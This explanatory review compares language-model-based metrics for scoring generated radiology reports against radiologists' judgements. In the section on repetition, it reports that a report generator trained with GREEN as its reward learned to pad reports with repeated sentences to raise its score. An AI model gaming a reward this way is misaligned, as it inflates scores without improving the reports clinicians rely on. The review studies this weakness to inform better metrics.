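In the example from the start of this reference, the candidate correctly reports the enlarged heart and the effusion, wrongly reports a pneumonia, and omits a pneumothorax and an old rib fracture. If the judge classes the fracture as insignificant, GREEN is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.50. Adding the fracture to the candidate raises GREEN to 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.60, while adding the pneumothorax instead raises it to 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. F1 rose by the same amount for either addition.

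Ostmeier and colleagues print a sample answer from the training data in which GPT-4 compared the reference report's "faint infiltrates in the upper middle right field" with the candidate report's "subpleural infiltrates in the upper dorsal right field". GPT-4 recorded one location error and three matched findings, which gives a score of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. It did not list the change from "faint" to "subpleural". Counting that as a second significant error would lower the score to 0.60. One of the three matches was the stock sentence "No other notable findings", which counted as much as a suspected infection.

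The instructions to GPT-4 also contain a contradiction. GPT-4 must identify false and omitted findings, each of which appears in only one report, but it must also "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports". Judges with these instructions still list such errors, so they seem not to follow the second instruction most of the time.

On ReXVal, the GREEN score reached a Kendall's tau of 0.63 with the radiologists' total error counts. The number of errors the GREEN model listed reached 0.79, close to the 0.81 between radiologists, partly because the radiologists' figure is also a count, while GREEN divides by a total that includes matched findings. Ostmeier and colleagues expected the matches to help when radiologists judge a report as a whole, so they also had two radiologists choose between two generated reports for each of 100 X-rays. Where the two agreed, their choice had the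 better GREEN score 62% of the time and the lower error count 57% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4, when asked directly which report was better, chose the same one only 23% of the time.

### What the six categories leave out

GREEN's categories cover false and omitted findings, location, severity, and comparisons with earlier scans. They have no place for several other clinical aspects:

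- **Size.** If a 3-cm mass becomes an 8-cm mass, the judge has to record the change as a severity error or leave it out.
- **Certainty.** If "indeterminate for pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia exists", the judge can call the pneumonia a false finding or treat it as a match.
- **Internal contradiction.** If a candidate describes the heart as normal in one sentence and severely enlarged in another, one of the sentences will probably match the reference and earn credit.

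A capable judge may still notice these errors, and Ostmeier and colleagues say that GREEN assesses uncertainty accurately. But if these errors have no category of their own, two judges can record the same error differently, and a developer cannot tell from the counts how often a generator gets sizes wrong. Corbière and colleagues' metric, RadMatch, grades certainty and measurements as separate attributes.

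A metric can also miscount errors that it has a category for. GREEN has a category for location errors, but its counts of significant location errors on ReXVal were further from the radiologists' average than any single radiologist's.

### Miscounted omissions

Language models used as judges detect false findings better than omissions. Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert one to three errors of a single type in RaTE-Eval's reference reports. With GREEN's instructions and GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, Kendall's tau between inserted and counted errors was 0.91 for false findings but 0.75 for omissions. Every judge they tested counted too few omissions when a report had more than one.

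A likely reason is that the judge can see a false finding in the candidate, but can only notice an omission by checking the candidate for each finding in the reference. Omissions are even harder to notice for clinicians who check a generated text, because they have no reference. Xie and colleagues give this as their reason for testing completeness first.

Judge models also miscount the total number of errors. On RadEvalExpert's generated chest X-ray reports, most combinations of model and instructions counted too many errors when radiologists had found fewer than six, and too few when they had found more. These counts therefore understate the gap between good and bad reports, which a rank correlation does not reveal.

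### Repetition as a way to raise GREEN

GREEN rewards matched findings, so a generator can raise its score by repeating correct findings if the judge counts the repeats. For example, a report with three matched findings and one significant error scores 3/4 = 0.75, but restating the three findings raises its score to 6/7 = 0.86.

*CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used GREEN scores to train CheXagent, a model that reads chest X-rays. CheXagent wrote four reports for each image, and each was scored against the radiologist's report with GREEN. The highest and lowest scorers became the good and bad examples for further training. With DPO, the most common training method, the settings with the highest GREEN score increased the average report from 55.8 to 140.2 words, compared with 58.4 words for the radiologists' reports. Most of the additional text repeated earlier sentences, either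 exactly or in other words.

The good examples were only 7% longer than the bad ones on average, so training greatly amplified a small bias. When a candidate report is longer than the reference, Hein and colleagues divide its score by the ratio of its length to the reference's, so a report twice as long gets half its GREEN score. When they chose the DPO settings with this corrected score, the average report length was 68.7 words. They did not use the corrected score to pick new training examples, because that would have required too much computing.

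The problem was less clear with CheXagent-2, a newer model whose reports were shorter than the radiologists' before training on GREEN. Training lengthened them from 46.8 to 60.9 words, close to the length of the radiologists' reports. The added length may be a real improvement.

BERTScore, which uses no medical knowledge, was the better training reward for the older model. It raised the average CheXbert F1 by up to 14%, compared with about 8% for GREEN, and showed no trade-off between length and score. With CheXagent-2, GREEN did slightly better. CheXbert F1 is a weak measure of report quality, so neither result establishes which reward produces better reports.

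Entailment scores have a similar weakness in their precision. Repeating a supported sentence raises RadFact's logical precision but not its logical recall, because recall counts sentences in the reference.

### A judge as rigid as a term matcher

A language model judge instructed to require explicit evidence can reject the inference that "lungs are clear" rules out wheezing, even if it is able to make that inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization* makes this argument about SOAP notes, the usual format for consultation notes, which cover subjective information (what the patient reports), objective information (examination and test results), assessment and plan. Doctors also draw conclusions when they write these notes, so a valid note contains statements that nobody made during the consultation.

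The paper, by researchers at the company Augnito, sorts the claims in a note into five tiers:

| Tier | In the conversation | In the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2. Paraphrase or other drug name | Glucophage | Metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning stomach pain, antacid use | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
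| 4. Overreach | No family history | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5. Contradiction | Denies alcohol | Alcohol-related condition | Hallucinated |

The researchers had a language model write notes for 100 anonymised conversations and compared two judges. The strict judge flagged any claim that was not explicit in the conversation. The inference-aware judge accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and conclusions that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. It also looked up each claim in sources such as SNOMED CT and flagged only those for which it found no basis.

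The strict judge flagged 35.2% of claims on average, the inference-aware judge 9.1%, and human annotators 10.4%. The strict judge rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting". On this claim it was more rigid than MEDCON, since the UMLS lists emesis and vomiting as one concept. The strict judge also rejected a plan to avoid penicillin when treating a stomach infection, because the patient's allergy was in a different section of the note.

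The result is good evidence that instructions can change a judge's verdicts as much as a change of metric would. It is weaker evidence that the inference-aware judge is right, because the paper compares only average rates. In a note with 100 claims, the judge could flag nine and the annotators a different ten, so their rates would be similar even though they disagreed on 19 claims. The inference-aware judge also differed from the strict one in its instructions and its access to medical sources, so it is unclear from the study which of these mattered.

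The paper's sample shows a drawback of a more lenient rule. The inference-aware judge accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the printed conversation includes no vital signs. The note also gives a smoking history of 15 pack-years (years of smoking multiplied by packs smoked per day), although the patient mentioned smoking for about fifteen years but not how much. A strict judge would be right to flag both statements.

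## Scoring location, severity, change and other clinical aspects separately

GREEN's six error categories leave out aspects such as size and certainty. Newer radiology metrics use a language model to turn each report into a list of findings, with each finding's location, severity and other clinical aspects in separate fields, and compare the fields. This approach is close to what Li and colleagues recommended after ReEvalMed. The metrics differ in which findings and aspects they include, how they compare two values, and how much a wrong value lowers the score.

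### CLEAR

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, turn each chest X-ray report into a table with a row for each condition and a column for each aspect:

1. A language model labels 13 conditions as positive, negative or unclear in both reports. These are CheXpert's labels without "no finding".
2. For each condition that the candidate correctly reports as present, a language model extracts five more aspects from both reports.
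3. A program compares the two tables and returns a separate score for each aspect.

| Aspect | Possible values | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Positive, negative, unclear | F1 for positive and for negative labels |
| First occurrence | Current, previous, not stated | Exact match |
| Change | Improving, stable, worsening, mixed, not stated | Exact match |
| Severity | Mild, moderate, severe, mixed, not stated | Exact match |
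| Location | List of phrases, such as "left mid lung atelectasis" | BLEU-4, ROUGE-L or a language model |
| Recommendation | List of phrases, such as "recommend follow-up at 4 weeks" | BLEU-4, ROUGE-L or a language model |

Fixed choices remove most of the problem of differences in wording. "Heart is mildly enlarged" and "mild cardiomegaly" should both be recorded as cardiomegaly, positive, mild. If the candidate report has "severe cardiomegaly" instead, CLEAR's severity score falls, while CheXbert F1 stays at 1.00.

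But the accuracy figures can overstate a generator's performance in two ways. "Not stated" is one of the possible values, so two reports that both omit the severity of an effusion count as agreeing on it. CLEAR also compares the five aspects only for conditions that the candidate report identifies, so a generator that reports only obvious conditions is scored on easier cases.

CLEAR's scores for location and recommendation again depend on matching words. For each phrase in the reference's list, CLEAR finds the most similar phrase in the candidate's list, and it averages these similarities. If the reference has "left lower lobe atelectasis", the candidate "left basilar atelectasis" gets a ROUGE-L of only 0.57, although it describes nearly the same place, while "right lower lobe atelectasis" gets 0.75, although it names the wrong lung. BLEU-4 is normally zero for both. The average covers only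 the reference's phrases, so a location that the candidate invents does not lower the score. Jiang and colleagues also had o1-mini, an OpenAI model, rate the similarity from 0 to 1, which avoids the dependence on wording.

### CLEAR's accuracy

To test the extraction, Jiang and colleagues built CLEAR-Bench from 100 abnormal MIMIC-CXR reports. Three radiologists labelled the 13 conditions in every report. A majority vote settled 1,268 of the 1,300 labels, and the radiologists resolved the other 32 by discussion. The table gives F1 against the final labels.

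| Labeller | Positive, average of 13 conditions | Positive, pooled | Negative, average of 13 conditions | Negative, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.934 | 0.476 | 0.815 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with five examples | 0.794 | 0.924 | 0.744 | 0.958 |
| CheXbert | 0.695 | 0.897 | 0.498 | 0.952 |
| CheXpert's rules | 0.674 | 0.888 | 0.522 | 0.948 |

The language models' advantage is largest in the averages over conditions, which suggests it comes mainly from rare conditions such as fractures. In the pooled figures, Llama beat CheXbert by 0.027 on positive labels and 0.006 on negative ones. GPT-4o was the best at recognising conditions that are present but did worse than CheXbert on negative labels. Part of the difference on negative labels probably comes from how they are defined. The radiologists could treat "lungs are clear" as a denial of several lung conditions, while CheXbert leaves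 a condition blank if the report does not mention it.

Radiologists also rated two language models' extractions of the other five aspects, giving 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct. They then corrected the mistakes, and the corrected extractions served as a standard for the automatic scores.

| Aspect | Radiologists' rating of Llama 3.1 8B | Radiologists' rating of GPT-4o | Automatic score of GPT-4o |
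|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | 0.662 | 0.777 | 0.737 |
| Change | 0.663 | 0.855 | 0.754 |
| Severity | 0.570 | 0.777 | 0.671 |
| Location | 0.757 | 0.867 | o1-mini 0.785, ROUGE-L 0.686, BLEU-4 0.500 |
| Recommendation | 0.404 | 0.936 | o1-mini 0.888, ROUGE-L 0.887, BLEU-4 0.885 |

The location row shows that rigid matching can underrate correct phrases even within a single aspect. Radiologists judged GPT-4o's location phrases mostly right, but BLEU-4 gave them only half the maximum score. The three automatic scores for recommendations are almost the same, probably because many reports contain no recommendation and "not stated" then matches exactly. Severity was among the hardest aspects for both models, so some severity errors that CLEAR finds in a generated report will be its own extraction errors.

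The paper reports Pearson correlations of 0.811 to 0.994 between CLEAR's automatic scores and the radiologists' ratings. Each correlation is based on only six pairs of averages (two models and three multiple-choice aspects) or four (two models and two phrase aspects). The 0.994 for o1-mini can be recalculated from its four pairs. The test also covered only how well a model extracts aspects from a single report. Radiologists did not rate any generated reports, so the results don't show whether CLEAR ranks generated reports as radiologists would.

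Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that CheXpert's list limits CLEAR's detail and anatomical coverage. Air under the diaphragm still has no row, and if a 3-cm mass becomes an 8-cm mass, the table stays the same unless a location phrase includes the size. The radiologists graded each condition on five levels of certainty, from "confidently absent" to "confidently present", but CLEAR merges "likely present" with "confidently present".

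### CRIMSON's weights

CRIMSON, which Baharoon and colleagues published in March 2026, has no fixed list of conditions and weights each finding by its urgency. GPT-5.2 extracts every abnormal finding from the two chest X-ray reports and assigns it a level:

| Level | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax, which compresses the heart and the other lung |
| Actionable but not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate pleural effusion, consolidation |
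| Not actionable | 0.25 | Extra rib in the neck, correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Worn spine, winding aorta |

The model can use the patient's age and the reason for the scan to choose the level. Aortic calcium is expected at age 75 and has a weight of 0, but at 25 it may need follow-up and have a weight of 0.5. MEDCON, RadGraph F1 and GREEN compare only the two texts, so they cannot make this distinction.

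When a finding appears in both reports, GPT-5.2 checks eight aspects: location, severity, shape and similar descriptions, measurements, certainty, change over time, and whether the candidate interprets the finding too cautiously or too boldly. An error that could alter the patient's treatment has a penalty of 0.5, and any other error has none. The instructions give explicit rules for the borderline:

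- The wrong lung is significant, but "apical" instead of "lateral" within the same lobe is not.
- "Large" instead of "small" is significant, but "tiny" instead of "small" is not.
- For a lung nodule under 6 mm, a difference of more than 2 mm is significant. For larger nodules the limit is 4 mm.

### A worked CRIMSON score

Let wᵢ be the weight of a finding that appears in both reports, and Eᵢ the sum of the penalties for its aspects. The credit for all such findings is

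C = Σ wᵢ × wᵢ / (wᵢ + Eᵢ)

Let F be the total weight of the candidate's false findings, and W the total weight of the reference's findings. Then

S = (C − F) / W

If S is zero or more, the CRIMSON score is S. If S is negative, the score is −A / (1 + A), where A = F − C, which keeps the score above −1. If W is zero, a candidate without false findings scores 1, and any other candidate scores −F / (1 + F).

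Suppose the reference has an urgent pneumothorax (weight 1) and a moderate left pleural effusion (weight 0.5), so the total weight W is 1.5. The candidate misses the pneumothorax and puts the effusion on the right. The credit for the effusion is 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25, and the score is 0.25 / 1.5 = 0.17. If the candidate also contains a false urgent finding, S is (0.25 − 1) / 1.5 = −0.50. A is then 0.75, and the score is −0.75 / 1.75 = −0.43.

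| Candidate | C | F | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both findings correct | 1.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pneumothorax correct, effusion missing | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Effusion correct, pneumothorax missing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Effusion on the wrong side, pneumothorax missing | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| No abnormal findings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effusion on the wrong side, pneumothorax missing, false urgent finding | 0.25 | 1 | −0.43 |

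A report that lists only normal findings scores zero when the patient has abnormal ones. Baharoon and colleagues set zero there because radiologists often start from a normal template and add what they see. A negative score therefore suggests that correcting the candidate report would take more work than editing the template.

CRIMSON ignores normal findings because radiologists vary in how many they list. When a patient has a pneumothorax, a candidate that says "no pneumothorax" therefore gets the same score as one that does not mention it. The same is true of FORTE once negative statements are deleted.

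The weights also depend on GPT-5.2 choosing the right level. Baharoon and colleagues compared its choices with those of three radiologists, for errors that both the model and the radiologist had found. The model agreed with the individual radiologists on 81.6%, 80.5% and 75.4% of these errors. Most disagreements were by one level, but a one-level change halves or doubles a weight, or turns 0.25 into 0. MedGemma, a smaller model that hospitals can run themselves, did nearly as well (80.3%, 76.7% and 73.5%) after training on 140,000 pairs of reports annotated by GPT-5.

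### RadMatch's findings, matches and grades

RadMatch, from September 2026, also covers CT and includes normal findings. Corbière and colleagues object that CRIMSON extracts, matches and grades in one unchecked call to a language model. RadMatch separates the steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads each report alone and lists all its findings. Each has a status (normal or abnormal), a side, any change since an earlier scan, any measurements, and a short statement with the remaining details.
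2. **Match.** The model groups findings about the same abnormality in the same organ, even if the reports contradict each other. "Moderate pulmonary oedema" and "no pulmonary oedema" therefore make one error, not an omission and a false finding. A group can hold several findings, so "bilateral effusions" can match a left and a right effusion. A program checks that no finding has dropped out, and repeats the call if one has.
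3. **Grade.** Within each group, fixed rules and the language model compare ten attributes. A difference is major if it would change the patient's care, and minor if the candidate is partly right.

The ten attributes are status, location, side, extent, grade (severity), appearance, diagnosis, certainty, comparison with earlier scans, and measurement. Fixed rules compare status and side, so they catch a swapped "left" and "right" as long as the model has extracted them correctly. The model judges location, extent, grade, appearance, diagnosis and certainty. Comparison with earlier scans and measurement are scored using both the rules and the model.

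Each finding's significance is also rated as critical, urgent, notable or routine. Corbière and colleagues adapted these tiers from the American College of Radiology's guidance on which findings radiologists must communicate quickly. RadMatch's main score is the number of errors above the routine tier, so lower is better. An error takes the highest tier among the findings involved, so wrongly denying an urgent finding is an urgent error.

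The tier of a normal finding depends on the reason for the scan. In an example from the paper, doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries):

| Reference | Candidate | Significant error? |
|---|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | Not mentioned | Yes, it leaves the clinical question open |
| Moderate pulmonary oedema | No pulmonary oedema | Yes, the status is reversed |
| Not mentioned | Right middle lobe pneumonia | Yes, the reference does not support it |
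| Moderate bilateral pleural effusions | Small right and moderate left pleural effusions | No |
| Mild cardiomegaly | Mild cardiomegaly | No |
| Stable thoracic spondylosis (wear of the spine) | Worsening thoracic spondylosis | No, the finding is routine |

The score is 3. CRIMSON would not notice the missing statement about the embolism, because it is a normal finding.

RadMatch gives no credit for correct findings, so a generator cannot improve its score by repeating them, as it can with GREEN. But RadMatch counts all errors above the routine tier equally, so a missed tension pneumothorax (critical) adds one to the count, the same as a missed 7-mm gallbladder polyp (notable). To tell such errors apart, a developer has to look at RadMatch's separate precision and recall for critical and urgent findings.

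The separate grades can show developers what to fix. Corbière and colleagues tested report generators on Merlin-CT, a collection of abdominal CT scans. NV-Reason-CT, one of the best, described 1,852 findings whose size was in the reference, but gave a size for only 13 of them. Another, nnFoundationViT, gave most of the sizes but got only 58% right. The first generator needs to learn to report measurements, and the second to measure more accurately.

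### The radiologists' audit of RadMatch

Corbière and colleagues had three radiologists check RadMatch's individual decisions, which has not been done for most metrics. The audit used 60 reports, 48 on CT scans and 12 on chest X-rays. The candidate reports came from 13 generators and six normal templates. RadMatch made 1,091 decisions in all, using the open model Gemma 4 31B as its judge. Each radiologist reviewed 20 reports and confirmed or corrected every match, error and grade.

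| RadMatch's decision | Radiologists' verdict |
|---|---|
| Matches between findings | 98.5% confirmed |
| Cases where it found no error | 99.4% confirmed |
| Errors that it counted | 93.6% confirmed |
| Errors that it called significant | 75 of 100 kept |
| Attribute differences that it graded minor or major | 32 of 44 kept |

RadMatch is better at finding errors than at judging their importance. The radiologists downgraded 25 errors that it had rated significant, 21 of them to insignificant, and raised only 10 to significant, so RadMatch tends to overstate significance. Its count was within one error of the corrected count for 88% of the reports.

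The figures probably overstate the agreement somewhat, because the radiologists saw RadMatch's decision before giving their own, and confirming a plausible decision is easier than finding a fault in it. Only one radiologist checked each report, so the audit cannot show whether another would have made the same corrections. This matters most for significance, on which the two radiologists reading each MetricEval-BodyCT report often disagreed. Separate scoring depends most on the attribute grades, but the 44 grades are too few to show which attributes are unreliable.

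### ReportQA, RadSEM and RadOT-Eval

Three metrics from June 2026 handle the aspects differently.

*ReportQA* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns the reference report into multiple-choice questions, which a language model tries to answer from the candidate report alone. Radiologists defined the possible findings, diagnoses and 15 kinds of attribute, including location, number, dimension, margin, severity and certainty. For chest X-rays, change over time comes under "chronicity". The set has about 660,000 questions on 6,857 reports, covering chest X-rays and CT scans of the brain, chest and abdomen. Shi and colleagues removed questions that the model could answer without a report and those it often got wrong even with the reference report.

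QAScore is the harmonic mean of a positive part and a negative part. The positive part is the share of answers about the reference's findings that are correct. If the candidate misses a finding, all questions about it count as wrong. The negative part is exp(−λ × FPR), where FPR is the share of findings absent from the reference that the candidate asserts, and λ sets the penalty.

Every question about the reference's findings has the same weight, so a finding counts for more if the reference describes it in more detail. Suppose the reference describes a pneumothorax, with two questions (presence and side), and an old rib fracture, with four (presence, side, number and age). A candidate that misses only the pneumothorax has a positive score of 4/6, and one that misses only the fracture has 2/6. With no false findings, their QAScores are 0.80 and 0.50, so missing the pneumothorax lowers the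 score less even though it is the more dangerous finding.

The results by attribute still show where generators are weak. Across the models and datasets that Shi and colleagues tested, accuracy was highest for presence and often close to zero for margin, enhancement and chronicity.

RadSEM, from Yang and colleagues, uses a language model to rewrite the Findings section as sentences that each contain one finding at one site, then pairs compatible sentences. Contradictory sentences, such as "effusion" and "no effusion", receive no credit, and other pairs receive up to 1. The credit is a third if one sentence is only a broader version of the other in its location or finding, 0.75 if the two share only some details, such as size or severity, and 0.5 if they share none. RadSEM then calculates separate F1 scores for abnormal and normal findings and weights them 0.9 and 0.1.

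The rewriting step removes recommendations and comparisons with earlier scans, so the score covers neither. If oedema "has improved" in the reference, a candidate with "has worsened" gets the same score as one with "has improved".

The score for a severity error depends on how the language model applies the rules. "Mild cardiomegaly" and "severe cardiomegaly" cannot both be true of one heart, so the model could reject the pair, and a report with no other findings would score 0. But the instructions also list severity as a detail, so the model could instead accept the pair with a credit of 0.5. A further rule for reports in which every sentence has a partner would then give a score of 1 − 0.25 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.875. Yang and colleagues call this rule intentionally mild and acknowledge that it may penalise missing details too little.

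*RadOT-Eval* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) separates the aspects that identify a finding from those a report can get wrong about it. A language model splits each chest X-ray report into units. An optimal transport algorithm then pairs them by distributing the weight of the reference's units over the candidate's units so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch depends on whether the finding is present or absent (40%), the finding itself (25%), the anatomy (20%) and the wording (15%). After the pairing, RadOT-Eval compares severity, uncertainty, change, devices and other descriptions. If the pairing also depended on change, an opacity that "has improved" might not pair with the same opacity described as "unchanged", and the metric would miss the error about change.

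A regression then predicts the number of errors from the mismatches. Liu and colleagues fitted it to the radiologists' error counts in ReXVal, so those counts determine how much weight each aspect gets.

Some details of the scoring still rely on rigid matching. If the language model gives the same finding different standard names in the two reports, the comparison falls back on shared words. The severity scale assigns 0.33 to "mild", 0.66 to "moderate", 1 to "severe" and 0.5 to any other word, so "small" and "large" count as equal if the model records them as severities.

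### Aspects and weights compared

The table shows which aspects can affect each metric's score. "Detail" means that the aspect is one of several details that can only reduce the credit for a matched finding. "Partly" means that the aspect has no field of its own or counts only in some cases.

| Aspect | CLEAR | CRIMSON | RadMatch | ReportQA | RadSEM | RadOT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
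| Severity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Detail | Yes |
| Measured size | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Detail | Partly |
| Change over time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Certainty | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Detail | Yes |
| Recommendations | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Normal or denied findings | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Findings outside a fixed list | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

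Only CLEAR scores recommendations, although a missing follow-up scan can harm a patient as much as a missed finding. The weights come from different sources:

| Metric | What counts for more | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Nothing, since each aspect has its own score | Radiologists helped to choose the aspects |
| CRIMSON | More urgent findings | The developers, with cardiothoracic radiologists |
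| RadMatch | Findings above the routine tier | The developers, from the American College of Radiology's categories |
| ReportQA | Findings that the reference describes in more detail | Nobody, since it follows from weighting questions equally |
| RadSEM | Abnormal findings | The developers |
| RadOT-Eval | Mismatches that predict more errors in ReXVal | A regression on six radiologists' error counts |

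### A pneumothorax on the wrong side

All six metrics include location, but they penalise the same location error very differently. Suppose the reference is "large left pneumothorax", the candidate is "large right pneumothorax", and neither report has other findings. The values below assume that each language model reads both reports correctly.

| Metric | Result |
|---|---|
| CLEAR | Presence and severity correct, ROUGE-L for location 0.50 |
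| CRIMSON | 0.67 |
| RadMatch | 1 significant error |
| ReportQA | 0.80, with one question each on presence, side and size |
| RadSEM | 0 |
| RadOT-Eval | A higher predicted number of errors, depending on the fitted regression |

If a moderate effusion on the wrong side were the only finding, CRIMSON would score it 0.50. This is oddly lower than its score for the more urgent pneumothorax. The penalty for a wrong side is always 0.5, so an urgent finding keeps a larger share of its credit (1 / 1.5 = 0.67) than a less urgent one (0.5 / 1 = 0.50).

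Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit on the grounds that a finding with a wrong detail still draws the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. This is a good reason when a radiologist checks the draft against the image, but a weaker one when a clinician acts on the text alone, for example to place a chest drain.

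## Whether added clinical aspects bring scores closer to clinicians

Li and colleagues recommended building more clinical aspects into metrics, but ReEvalMed does not test whether doing so brings scores closer to clinicians' judgement. They measured how existing metrics respond to changed locations, severities and other details. Several later studies of radiology reports are relevant to the question, although most were meant to promote a new metric.

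A fair test would score the same reports twice with the same judge, once with the added aspects and once without, and compare both sets of scores with the same clinicians' assessments. Comparing CRIMSON with GREEN can't isolate the effect of the added aspects, because CRIMSON also has urgency weights, a different formula and a stronger judge. If CRIMSON agrees better with radiologists, any of these differences could be the reason.

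A judge's list of errors can agree closely with radiologists' counts while the score calculated from that list agrees poorly. Suppose one candidate has eight matched findings and four significant errors, and another has one of each. GREEN scores the first 8/12 = 0.67 and the second 1/2 = 0.50, so it ranks the first higher, but a radiologist who counts errors would rank the second higher.

### RadMatch and CRIMSON against earlier metrics

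The newest metrics do better in their developers' published comparisons. Corbière and colleagues correlated scores from RadMatch, which grades ten attributes of each finding, with radiologists' error counts on four benchmarks. The table gives the correlations as Kendall's tau-b.

| Metric | ReXVal, all errors | RadEvalExpert, significant errors | RadPref, significant errors | MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors |
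|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| GREEN score | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

RadMatch returns an error count, while the other metrics return scores. GREEN's own error count reached 0.79 on ReXVal, the same as RadMatch, with six categories instead of ten attributes. When Bologna and colleagues ran GREEN's instructions with three recent language models on the Findings sections of RadEvalExpert, GREEN's score reached only 0.29 to 0.33, but its error count reached 0.51 to 0.56. RadMatch reached a similar 0.52, although on a different part of the benchmark. Much of RadMatch's lead on the chest X-ray benchmarks therefore seems to come from comparing an error count, rather than a score, with the clinicians' error counts.

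Corbière and colleagues also ran RadMatch on the models that the older metrics use, to rule out the judge model as the reason for its higher results. On ReXVal it reached 0.79 with both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, compared with 0.63 for GREEN and 0.65 for CRIMSON. This controls for the judge model but still compares a count with a score.

CRIMSON's result on RadEvalExpert is also weak in absolute terms. Its correlation with the significant errors radiologists identified was 0.23, slightly lower than the 0.24 for the number of words in the candidate.

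The most striking result in CRIMSON's favour comes from RadJudge, the 30 ranking problems that Baharoon and colleagues built. CRIMSON solved all 30, while GREEN solved 10, CheXbert, RaTEScore and RadCliQ 8 each, BERTScore 6, RadGraph F1 5, BLEU 4 and ROUGE-L 2.

Three radiologists had agreed on every answer in RadJudge, but its ten categories of problems closely follow CRIMSON's own rules. One category tests the use of the patient's age and the reason for the scan, which GREEN does not receive. Others test whether a metric ignores normal findings, gives partial credit, or weights findings by clinical significance. GREEN solved none of the problems on patient context, normal findings or significance, but it solved all three problems on location, which it does cover. Some problems require a tie, with scores no more than 0.01 apart. CRIMSON easily produces exact ties because it gives benign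 findings a weight of zero, but a continuous score such as BERTScore rarely will. RadJudge shows that GPT-5.2 can apply CRIMSON's rules and that three radiologists endorse the results, but not how often such cases occur in ordinary reports.

RadPref is a broader test because radiologists rated whole reports. Baharoon and colleagues found that CRIMSON matched the radiologists' preferences better than the older metrics did, and Corbière and colleagues reproduced its result, a tau-b of 0.64 and a Pearson's r of 0.82. RadMatch had the same tau-b but a lower r, 0.76, perhaps because it returns whole numbers and gave both candidates the same count in 26 of the 100 cases. However, CRIMSON was no better than GREEN or RadFact at predicting how many significant errors the radiologists counted in the same reports (see the table). CRIMSON's design may therefore help more with predicting overall preference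 than with predicting the number of errors.

### Covering more aspects

Baharoon and colleagues also correlated plain error counts from GREEN and CRIMSON with the number of significant errors that radiologists found in ReXVal's candidates. They also tested a CRIMSON count that weights errors by severity. The table gives Kendall's tau for the 50 candidates that each older metric had selected, with the averages in the last row calculated from the rows above.

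| Candidates selected by | GREEN score | CRIMSON score | GREEN count | CRIMSON count | CRIMSON weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert similarity | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| BERTScore | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

CRIMSON's unweighted count covers more aspects than GREEN's and uses a stronger judge, yet it agrees with the radiologists no better. GREEN's correlations and confidence intervals are identical to the second decimal in the CheXbert and RadGraph groups, which looks like a copying error, so the values for one group may be wrong. But CRIMSON's count does no better in the other two groups either.

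An ablation by Corbière and colleagues comes closest to the fair test. They ran RadMatch's full procedure with Gemma 4 31B, and also gave the same model both reports in a single prompt and asked only for the number of clinically significant errors. The table compares RadMatch's count of all errors with the radiologists' total, and its count of significant errors with theirs.

| Benchmark | Radiologists' count | Single prompt | RadMatch |
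|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | All errors | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| RadEvalExpert | Significant errors | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| RadPref | All errors | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| RadPref | Significant errors | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | All errors | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | Significant errors | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The single prompt did about as well as the full procedure on the chest X-ray benchmarks and clearly better on all errors in body CT. The comparison is slightly uneven because the single prompt used random sampling and RadMatch did not, but this is unlikely to have favoured the single prompt.

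Location and severity may still matter to radiologists. Naming them adds little because a capable language model can notice a pneumothorax on the wrong side without being told to check sides. The criticism by Li and colleagues applied mainly to metrics such as CheXbert F1, which has no label for the side and so cannot detect the error. Adding location to such a metric might change its scores much more, but none of these ablations tests this.

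Breaking the score down has other benefits, such as showing developers what to fix. RadMatch also does not reward repetition. When Corbière and colleagues repeated the whole text of each ReXVal candidate, the average GREEN score rose by 0.08, while RadMatch's count changed by 0.02 errors, within the margin of error. Developers who want to diagnose or train a generator have reasons to prefer RadMatch even if a single prompt ranks reports equally well.

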